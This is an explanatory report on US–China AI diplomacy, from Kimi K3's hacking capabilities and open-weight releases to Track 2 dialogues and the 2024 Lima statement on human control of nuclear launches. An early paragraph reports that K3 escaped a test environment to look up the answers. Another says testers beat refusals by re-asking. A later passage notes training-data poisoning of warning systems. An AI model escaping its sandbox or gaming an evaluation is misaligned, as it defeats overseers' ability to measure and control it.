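K3.1 Pro has probably crossed the Beijing cyber line, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, may already have done so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone had told it to and given it access. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence about whether K3 could attack banks or power grids. But the Beijing line requires only "serious financial losses", and a small company can suffer those.

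The scientists' statements probably had little to do with Moonshot's decision. Six months earlier, the London group had asked developers to use the same method, removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models, but its request was about biology. Moonshot had more immediate reasons to look responsible. The British and American institutes had reported in July that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and K3 drew further scrutiny in August when it escaped from a test environment to look up the answers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The White House had also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips.

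The Chinese government was also worried about AI hacking. A week before the launch, China proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that generate malware, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before the proposal, but it may have known what regulators were planning.

### What open weights do to any limit

Most of the safeguards in American company policy depend on the developer running the model. A company can watch for suspicious requests, ban a user, improve a filter that someone has beaten, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up the ability to do any of this. Refusals trained into the model remain after publication, but they offer little protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally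 refused a hacking task, and that the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo, because there is no filter to switch off. A user could still retrain the model on hacking manuals, but this takes more skill and money than removing refusals. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer to run, but criminals can rent the hardware, and smaller models tend to match larger ones over time.

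Open weights also do a lot of good. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' data to anyone, and a company that can't afford a security team can search its old software for flaws. Moonshot makes this argument, which is fair because defenders can fix a weakness once they find it. But defenders can't make people immune to a disease as quickly as they can patch software, so the case for withholding dangerous knowledge is stronger in biology.

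When one developer restricts a dangerous model and others publish theirs, the restriction only delays access to dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 AISI estimated the delay for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses, as the companies selected by Anthropic do, but a red line is supposed to last longer. A lasting red line would have to cover the best open-weight developers, most of which are Chinese.

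### Why misuse was the easiest subject to discuss

The US and China can discuss criminals and terrorists more easily than anything else on the Beijing list. Officials can warn about them without accusing the other government, and neither military has to give anything up. Both governments already prosecute people who make nerve agents or hack into banks. In 2004 both voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. Many of the measures, such as DNA screening, also work without the other side's help.

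Loss of control has few of these advantages. Many officials doubt it will happen, and preventing it might require stopping a national champion from building its best model.

Scientists from both countries had also publicly agreed on the danger. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that AI could help more people make dangerous pathogens and could make the worst pathogens worse. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Brian Tse, Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosafety centre, and people from Anthropic and Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA. The London declaration then focused on non-state attackers, and the two governments took up the subject in their own talks in 2026. But the subject suits both governments so well that they could easily have chosen it without the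 scientists.

The focus on non-state actors leaves out the most capable attackers, which are states. The conventions forbid states to build biological weapons, but no comparable treaty forbids them to hack each other. The United States has accused Chinese state hackers of getting into American power and water networks, and China accuses the United States of similar operations. An agreement about non-state actors would not affect state hacking by either country. It would also do little about insiders, who already have access to laboratories and can get around many of the checks.

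Company safeguards have the same gap. Anthropic designed its 2025 security standard to stop criminal groups from stealing its model weights, but not to stop the best-equipped states. A state that stole the weights would have the model without the filters.

Even on misuse by non-state actors, the two governments will find it harder to agree about open weights. The best American models are closed, while China's leading developers publish the weights of many of theirs. A ban on releasing dangerous weights would therefore restrict China more, and Beijing could reasonably ask what it would get in return.

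## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track 2 dialogue between Americans and Chinese on military uses of AI. The IDAIS scientists wrote mostly about what AI companies build. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue say they agreed, before Presidents Biden and Xi did, that humans must control nuclear launch decisions.

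### How it began

Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, described the dialogue's history at a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). After Tsinghua held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum in July 2019, Brookings asked CISS's chair, Fu Ying, about starting a dialogue between the two countries. The first round took place in Beijing that October. The teams had met eleven times by January 2025, usually in third countries, or online during the pandemic. The fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, drew more than 40 people, according to CISS (2026). The dialogue's funding has come from the Berggruen Institute, which later hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, and from the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest.

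Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, feared that each military would misread the other's intentions and build up its AI in response. He also thought it made sense to start with the two leading AI powers because, in his view, rules on nuclear weapons had first emerged between the two superpowers and then spread.

The teams kept their discussions confidential until December 2020, when *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described the first three rounds. The participants had asked which targets and which training data should be off limits for AI weapons, how much human oversight such weapons need, and what part the two countries should play in setting international norms. The Chinese team suggested grading weapons on a five-level scale, from semi-automated to fully automated. Both teams affirmed that AI weapons should comply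 with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, stressed that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

### Who took part

Few of the leading participants were AI scientists. Fu Ying had served as vice foreign minister, ambassador to Britain, and head of the national legislature's foreign affairs committee. Colin Kahl, who was leading the American team by 2025, had been Biden's under secretary of defense for policy. Ryan Hass of Brookings had handled China policy in the Obama White House. Xiao said that CISS also drew on a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, who met among themselves between rounds even when they couldn't attend the dialogue.

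CISS has links to the Chinese state and military. CISS (2026) reports that researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese military's main research institute, attended its seminar on military AI in July. In June, according to CISS, Xiao drew on official documents to explain "China's understanding" of key concepts at UN consultations on military AI. An academic Beijing disapproved of would be unlikely to get that job. These links show that ideas from the dialogue could reach Chinese officials, but they don't show which ideas did.

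### Memos and war games

In the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos on how AI systems can fail. Meserole considers some of them the most useful documents from those rounds. If American officers believe that China's military doesn't understand how unreliable AI can be, they may expect it to deploy unsafe systems quickly and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. A Chinese memo describing the same failures Americans worry about removes that reason to cut corners. Meserole thinks the memos helped counter people who wanted to rush AI into military use, though he named no programme that either country slowed down.

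The teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, said they began as simple hypotheticals and later became war games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. In one kind of game, an AI system made a mistake during a conventional war, and the players had to work out how to stop the fighting from escalating. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that either country's system could have failed, which let people discuss an accident without first accusing anyone.

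The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, so each could see what the other feared. Even the first set included AI and nuclear weapons, and Schneider was surprised that the participants were willing to discuss them. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part, remembered almost everyone insisting on keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what the machine does.

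### A glossary with two sets of definitions

The most tangible product of the dialogue is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which appeared on 30 August 2024 alongside a Chinese counterpart, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The two teams share only a list of subjects and each wrote its own definitions, although people often call the result a shared glossary. Neither set of definitions is official.

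The teams deliberately kept separate definitions. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the work in 2023, said that comparing definitions of "meaningful human control" showed how the countries' technological traditions and security cultures differed. A single compromise definition might have hidden these differences. The American definition requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that the weapon has been properly designed and tested. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons uses a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

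At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each team defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Under the American definition, an "existential risk" need only permanently harm a fifth of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The IDAIS scientists use the same phrase for something much closer to extinction, so an official who hears it from both groups could easily think they are warning of the same thing.

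### Did the dialogue lead to the nuclear statement?

At the January 2025 webinar, Kahl said that human control of nuclear launch decisions had been an area of agreement in the dialogue, and that participants were "proud to say" that Biden and Xi had endorsed it in Lima two months earlier. He did not quite say that the dialogue had caused the endorsement, but Forrest said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is unlikely, because the glossary had been out for only eleven weeks and the American version has no entry on nuclear launch.

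Kahl's version fits the order of events better, but the US government had taken the same position well before Lima.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 2020 | Fu and Allen publish the teams' first agreements, which cover AI weapons in general but do not mention nuclear launch |
| March 2021 | A US commission urges Washington to affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China |
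| August 2022 | The United States, Britain and France commit to human control in a joint paper on nuclear weapons |
| October 2022 | The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review makes a similar commitment |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI |
| April 2024 | Brookings reports that the two teams agree on human control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva |
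| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control in Lima |

The idea came from outside the dialogue. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission called human authorisation of nuclear weapons use "existing U.S. policy", citing a 2020 Pentagon handbook that requires the president's explicit approval for any such use. It admitted that nobody could verify a Chinese or Russian promise not to automate launch decisions, but thought one could still help, because a country that trusts its rivals to keep that promise has less reason to automate its own decisions.

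The idea may even have come to the dialogue from the US government. Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon when it published the 2022 review, and he later led the American team. The teams have not published the date of their agreement on nuclear launch. If they reached it after October 2022, the Americans were asking Chinese experts to accept something that Washington had already announced.

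It is harder to judge whether the dialogue influenced the wording. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the 2022 joint paper promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which is broad enough to cover the analysis of radar warnings. The common understanding described in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* covers only "the final decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Lima statement is similarly narrow. The dialogue might therefore have helped Washington learn how much Beijing would accept. But the NSCAI had also limited its proposal to the decision itself, and American diplomats could have narrowed their position to make agreement easier even without the dialogue.

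The case that the dialogue influenced policy is strongest for China. The NSCAI wrote in 2021 that Beijing had resisted a regular official dialogue on strategic security for almost a decade, so unofficial meetings were among the few places where well-connected Chinese experts could hear the American argument and test it in a crisis game. By April 2024, a Chinese team with good access to its government had accepted the principle, seven months before Xi did. The timing and the team's access are consistent with the dialogue having influenced Xi, but there is no public record of a participant briefing his advisers on this point or of a Chinese official citing the dialogue.

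The dialogue therefore probably made the principle more familiar in Beijing, and perhaps made it look safer to accept. It did not originate the idea, and there is little evidence that it supplied the wording. American officials could also have proposed the principle to China directly once official talks began. A Chinese document showing that the government first took the principle seriously after hearing from CISS would justify giving the dialogue much more credit.

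The presidents also influenced the dialogue. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, the teams discussed AI and nuclear weapons "building on the consensus" the presidents had reached in Lima, according to CISS's report on the meeting (2025). Once Xi had endorsed the principle, Chinese experts could presumably discuss it with foreigners at less political risk.

### Sanctions, mistrust and deniability

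The participants are fairly open about having achieved little else. Xiao said the dialogue had met its original aim of building understanding among the experts, but that tension between the governments had limited its progress and that each new round of sanctions made talking harder. Schneider said the United States had published policies on military AI while the American team was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. Hass described progress as "jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that suddenly achieved a lot.

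The teams also disagreed about where AI was heading. In January 2025 Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in all areas, though Xiao said experts in China argued fiercely about this. Schneider thought the more urgent question was when leaders would come to believe that a system was intelligent enough to make strategic decisions, because they might then let it make them even if that belief was wrong.

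*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by the Brookings scholar Sisson, includes replies from members of both teams that explain why it is hard to go beyond the Lima principle. Kahl notes that an observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, or military from civilian software. Proving compliance could mean showing a rival the inside of a weapon. Sun Chenghao of CISS warns that a human nominally in control often does little more than give formal approval. Kahl still proposes a further pledge that neither country use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and control. This would restrict what each country does to the other, while the Lima principle covers only what each does with its own weapons.

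In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. He proposes that experts divide the process into steps and look for red lines that both countries could accept. He also suggests including Britain, France and Russia, although Britain and France had made their own commitment in 2022.

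R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, answered sceptics of such talks on a Brookings podcast in July 2026. He said that governments have "total deniability" about what unofficial experts agree on, and can adopt some of their ideas or none. He compared this to UN expert groups on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments can also ignore. He did not claim that unofficial experts have better access than diplomats.

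This is a reasonable defence of holding the talks, but it makes their influence harder to prove. A government that borrows a deniable idea has no reason to name its source, and the organisers can suggest they deserve credit with little risk that an official will contradict them.

The dialogue's influence looks weak in one case, the official talks between the two governments. Brookings wrote in April 2024 that the teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. The official talks took place the next month, after almost five years of unofficial ones. On the same podcast as Edelman, Hass called the official talks "shambolic" and said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

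### Other unofficial channels

Another Track 2 group met in Thailand while officials were meeting in Geneva, or shortly afterwards. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, its American members included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The group used a method much like Schneider's. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" to kill a foreign pilot. The participants soon realised that nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the country responsible could show how it had tested the weapon, so they began drafting standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents.

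The Thailand group has better evidence of access to the US government than Brookings has published for its own dialogue. The American participants discussed their plans with Pentagon officials before the talks and were due to meet them again afterwards. One participant said anonymously that without Track 2 talks AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit. That may be true, but the two governments had other reasons to discuss AI that month. ChatGPT had made every government pay attention to AI, and both countries had signed a declaration on AI risks at the British summit two weeks earlier.

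The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met Chinese AI experts privately, in Geneva in July and October 2023. Such meetings could change how a company tests its models without any government action, but too little about them is public to say whether they did.

A dialogue on the digital economy is much more open about its conclusions and publishes recommendations to both governments. Its participants include former officials, academics and people from industry. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of its eighth round, held in Beijing that October. The participants recommended that the two countries promote red lines for AI safety together at the UN and elsewhere, and promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's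 AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also asked for official talks on AI safety and for a separate high-level dialogue, protected from political pressure, where leading laboratories and safety experts could discuss loss of control.

Publishing such a list makes it easier to compare it with what the governments later did. Seven months after the meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI. But CISS, Brookings and many others had been asking for this, so the agreement is weak evidence that this group had influence. A promise not to attack data centres would be stronger evidence, because fewer people have proposed it.

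The participants also found that "AI safety" is hard to translate precisely into Chinese, because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. Americans who talk about AI security usually mean weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, while a Chinese official may also have political content in mind. The group therefore thought that making the two countries' tests compatible was more realistic in the near term than adopting the same standards.

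### Where the two countries' documents agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in government and company documents. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, and judged how closely the two countries' views matched.

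| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Users not knowing enough about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; testing, including simulated attacks |
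| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on inputs; legal liability; pilot projects |

The American and Chinese documents agree most on the qualities any buyer would want in a product. The dangers on the Beijing list of red lines mostly fall under "dangerous capabilities", where agreement is moderate and uneven. Both countries' documents mention AI that helps make chemical or biological weapons, but a Chinese government think tank tested for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. American tests were meant to measure how much AI adds to a person's ability to make such weapons. A Chinese standards committee included chemical and biological weapons in one draft of its 2024 safety rules and then removed them. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about self-replication and evasion of human control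 in the Chinese documents, but far more in the American ones.

These ratings depend on the researchers' judgement, especially their choice of documents. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Many more of the Chinese documents than the American ones were company papers, which give a company's views rather than its government's.

Common ground in documents is also a poor guide to what leaders will agree on. None of the categories covered nuclear launch, which Biden and Xi addressed seven months after the researchers collected the documents.

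## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already agreed on this principle and took some pride in the result. But officials negotiated the one-sentence statement, which came about seventeen months after a first public proposal.

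### From a speech to a summit

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the proposal in a speech on 2 June 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (Sullivan, 2023). He suggested that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) could lower the risk of nuclear war by notifying each other of missile launches, setting up crisis channels, being more open about their nuclear doctrines, and keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for the command, control and use of nuclear weapons.

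Beijing had reason to be wary of this list. In the same speech, Sullivan said that China was on track to have as many as 1,500 warheads by 2035 and complained that it would not disclose the size of its forces. The Deccan Herald reported that Chinese officials had so far refused even to discuss limits on their nuclear weapons. They could easily have seen the human-in-the-loop idea as a way to draw them into such talks.

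Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted a former American official who expected any agreement to be "low-hanging fruit", and other experts thought a promise about nuclear weapons might qualify. The South China Morning Post reported that the presidents were set to pledge a ban on AI in nuclear warhead control.

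Biden and Xi made no pledge about AI in the control of nuclear weapons at their 2023 meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) mentions only "U.S.-China government talks" on the risks of advanced AI. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites a New York Times report that the two sides did not set up formal discussions on AI in nuclear command and control, and that Sullivan would instead keep raising the subject with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

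Other countries also hesitated. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on military AI that other countries could endorse, and it included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. Washington dropped the clause from the November version, in the same month that it was asking Xi to accept the same principle. Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins said Washington removed it "so that it did not become a stumbling block" for other states, but she did not name the states that had objected.

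### Seven hours in Geneva

The talks the presidents had promised at Woodside took place in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 and produced no agreement. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side met for seven hours.

The usual explanation is that the two delegations had different expertise and goals. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

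The official lists of participants suggest that this explanation is slightly too simple. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Chinese delegation included the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, which writes China's AI rules. Policy officials led both delegations. Neither government listed its defence ministry, although MacCarthy and Schonander say that the meeting focused on military uses of AI.

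The governments also had different complaints. According to the American statement, the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), reports a "stern stance" on American restrictions and calls for the UN to lead on AI governance. From Beijing's point of view, Washington was cutting off the chips that China needed for advanced AI while inviting China to discuss its dangers. Washington refused to trade chips for safety promises, so it had little to offer except the argument that both countries would be safer.

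Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called a promise about nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" in Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. Earlier in the month of the talks, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, an American official had publicly urged China to match the promise the United States had made in 2022. China did not do so in Geneva.

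In late August, Sullivan held two days of talks with Wang Yi in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) reported that the Chinese account of those talks pointed to a second round on AI, but that round did not happen while Biden was in office. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety, though it credits the Geneva meeting with later producing an agreement. The channel between Sullivan and Wang seems a more likely source of the Lima sentence, because the two men had been assigned the nuclear question at Woodside and spoke for their presidents.

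### One meeting, two readouts

Each government published its own readout of the Lima meeting, and the presidents signed nothing. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) printed the two readouts together. The English versions differ in the rest of what they say about AI, but they describe the need for human control in exactly the same words, so officials almost certainly agreed on that wording in advance.

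| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | The presidents "stressed" the same need |
| Risks of AI | The leaders affirmed the need to address them and to improve AI safety | No mention |
| Military AI | Both countries should develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No mention |
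| Cooperation on AI | The leaders affirmed the need to improve it and to promote "AI for good for all" | Almost the same |

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), a longer English account by the state news agency Xinhua, leaves out the same two subjects. This omission does not show that Beijing rejected what the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports about military AI. The readout's phrase "prudent and responsible" is close to China's own wording in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which asked major countries to take that attitude to military AI. Beijing may not have wanted to present the whole subject as something it was settling with Washington.

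In both readouts, the sentence about nuclear weapons appears in a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short report on the Chinese government's website, makes the connection to AI explicit by adding the words "instead of AI".

The Chinese text, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, is also slightly ambiguous. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the English says, or that the two countries should stick to an earlier decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The second reading sounds more like a description of existing policy. The difference would matter only if the governments argued about what they had promised.

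The Chinese readout of the Lima meeting lists four red lines that Xi said the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and its right to development. Neither the Chinese nor the US readout uses the term for the sentence on nuclear weapons.

### Why one sentence took more than a year

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, acknowledges that the statement may look trivial, because hardly any reasonable person would want AI to control nuclear weapons. But he writes that with the Chinese government, "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Sullivan negotiated the statement, so he has an interest in making the negotiation sound difficult. Still, the failure at Woodside supports his account, as does China's refusal to endorse a text at a Seoul summit on military AI two months before Lima.

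He gives two reasons for the delay. One is that Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. *Too Much Too Soon* suggests that "reactive devaluation", the tendency to value an offer less when it comes from an adversary, may have played a part. The United States had already made the promise on its own, so only China would have had to change its position, and at its rival's suggestion.

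China also had a more practical reason for caution, since the country with the smaller arsenal gains more from secrecy. RSIS cited estimates from January 2024 that put China's arsenal at about 500 warheads and the American one at 3,708. An enemy who doesn't know where the weapons are or how they are commanded can't be confident of destroying them all. A promise about how China decides to launch could lead other countries to ask about the rest of its system.

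Sullivan's other reason is that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China's acceptance of it in a deal with Washington would "open daylight between Russia and China". Russia may have had military reasons to object. The Deccan Herald noted that some countries see automation as a possible deterrent, because computers could strike back even if a surprise attack had killed the leadership. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s, although the system reportedly left the last step to a small crew in a bunker.

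Export controls made negotiations harder, but China's acceptance of the sentence on control of nuclear weapons doesn't seem to have depended on easing them. Xi attacked the controls in his opening remarks in Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), but still accepted the sentence. China got no relief in return. Sullivan said the same day that he would advise Trump's team to keep the controls, and two weeks later the Biden administration tightened them.

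Sullivan did not explain why Xi agreed in November 2024. In Sullivan (2024), *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, a reporter asked how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul. Sullivan replied that he could not speak for China's decision-making, and added only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

The wording probably helped, because the Lima sentence was narrower than the clause Washington had dropped from its declaration in 2023. The timing may also have helped. Trump had won the American election eleven days earlier, so Xi was making a small concession to Biden, who had two months left in office to ask for more.

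### What happens before the decision

When an American satellite detects heat that might come from a missile launch, computers and duty officers first have to tell whether the source is a missile, a space rocket or a large fire. If it looks like a missile attack, analysts work out how many missiles there are and where they are going, and check whether radars have detected them too. Senior officers then describe the situation to the president and present prepared options, which range from waiting to a large nuclear strike. The president decides, and any launch order goes to the crews. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

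| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Pick out possible launches from satellite and radar data | No |
| Assessment | Estimate whether an attack is real, who launched it and what it will hit | No |
| Options | Draft responses, rank them or leave some out | No |
| Decision and order | Choose whether to launch | Yes, a human must choose |

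Either country could use AI at the first three steps and still keep its word. By the time the president decides, AI might have shaped nearly everything the president knows.

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system examines 10,000 harmless signals a year and correctly dismisses 99.99 percent of them, which leaves one false alarm a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, and that the system would never miss one. Over a thousand years, it would raise about a thousand false alarms and one true one. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is therefore about 0.1 percent, but a president who hears that the system is "99.99 percent accurate" might think an attack is almost certain.

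In the assessment step, officers can improve on these odds by checking other sensors and asking whether anyone has a reason to attack. But if the assessment is done by the same AI model, or by another trained on the same data, it may repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, give further reasons to distrust such systems. Developers have little data to train them on, so a model that works well in simulations may struggle in a real crisis. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, possibly without anyone noticing until it missed one. People under pressure may also rely too heavily on a machine because its advice seems more objective than a colleague's.

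The list of options matters as well. If the software ranks three strikes by their chance of success and puts "wait for radar confirmation" last, the president can still choose to wait. Even if the software leaves waiting off the list, the president is still in control, at least in the sense that a human makes the choice.

A ban on AI in early warning would not necessarily make anyone safer. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm. The incident is an argument for keeping humans in the loop, but a better system might not have made the mistake. Faster detection could also give a president more time to think, unless the military uses the time saved to speed up the response.

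The statement leaves unclear whether automatic retaliation is allowed. In peacetime, a leader could switch on a system that would fire if it detected nuclear explosions at home and lost contact with the capital. The leader's defenders could say that a human made the decision by turning it on. The more natural reading is that a human has to decide at the time the weapons are used, but neither readout settles the point.

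### What the United States had already promised

The Lima statement was narrower than existing US policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This broader commitment still doesn't rule out AI in warning and assessment, because a human can be in the loop and do little more than pass on what the computer reports.

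Outside experts claim some credit for this policy. The Arms Control Association says its senior fellow Michael Klare organised a consultation in 2020 with the NSCAI, the AI commission that Congress set up. The association asked the commission to stress human control over all decisions about nuclear weapons. It also wanted "tripwires" in command systems that would block an escalation until a human approved it. The association says the commission adopted these recommendations and that the commission's final report influenced the 2022 review.

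This is a documented route from experts to officials, and the experts spoke before the policy appeared. But the association is describing its own success, and the commission treated human authorisation as existing policy. The association may have helped to get an existing practice written down in stronger terms. These were Americans lobbying an American commission, so the episode provides little evidence about dialogue with China. The IDAIS red lines, which scientists drew up in Beijing in March 2024, did not include nuclear launch.

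In October 2024, a month before the Lima statement, the Biden administration made the promise an instruction to agencies. The framework accompanying the president's national security memorandum on AI prohibits them from using AI to remove the human from the actions that the 2022 review describes. The Lima statement came too late to have caused this, but the framework may have made it easier for American diplomats to show that they meant what they were asking for.

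The defence authorisation law for 2025, which Congress passed in December, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". This statement of policy creates no criminal offence. The Biden–Xi statement in Lima probably had little influence on it, because members of both parties had been trying to legislate on the subject since April 2023, when they introduced a bill to bar federal money for nuclear launches by autonomous systems.

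Sullivan admitted in Lima that Trump's team had not assured him that it would stand by the agreement. The law binds Trump's administration until Congress changes it, but the framework is easier to undo. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum, and told officials to review the policies that followed from the order. There are some signs that the principle survived. For instance, Trump's treasury secretary said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

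### What changed in China

The clearest change in China is that its president endorsed the principle and official media repeated it in Chinese and English. NHPR reported that China had never made such a statement before.

It is much harder to tell whether anything changed in the Chinese military. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. A country that intends to fire only after an attack has less need for speed, because its leaders can wait until the first warheads land and be certain the attack is real.

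The Pentagon believes that China is moving away from retaliating only after it is hit. Its annual reports on the Chinese military describe work on satellites and radars that would support an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch after it detected incoming missiles but before they exploded. Chinese leaders would then have minutes to decide whether to launch, based on data from their sensors and software. This would make the three steps that the Lima sentence leaves out more important.

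### The vote at the United Nations

A year after Lima, other countries tried to extend the principle. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, took note of the American–Chinese affirmation and urged other states to make similar ones. It also demanded human "control and oversight" over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just the decision to fire, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI would not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own.

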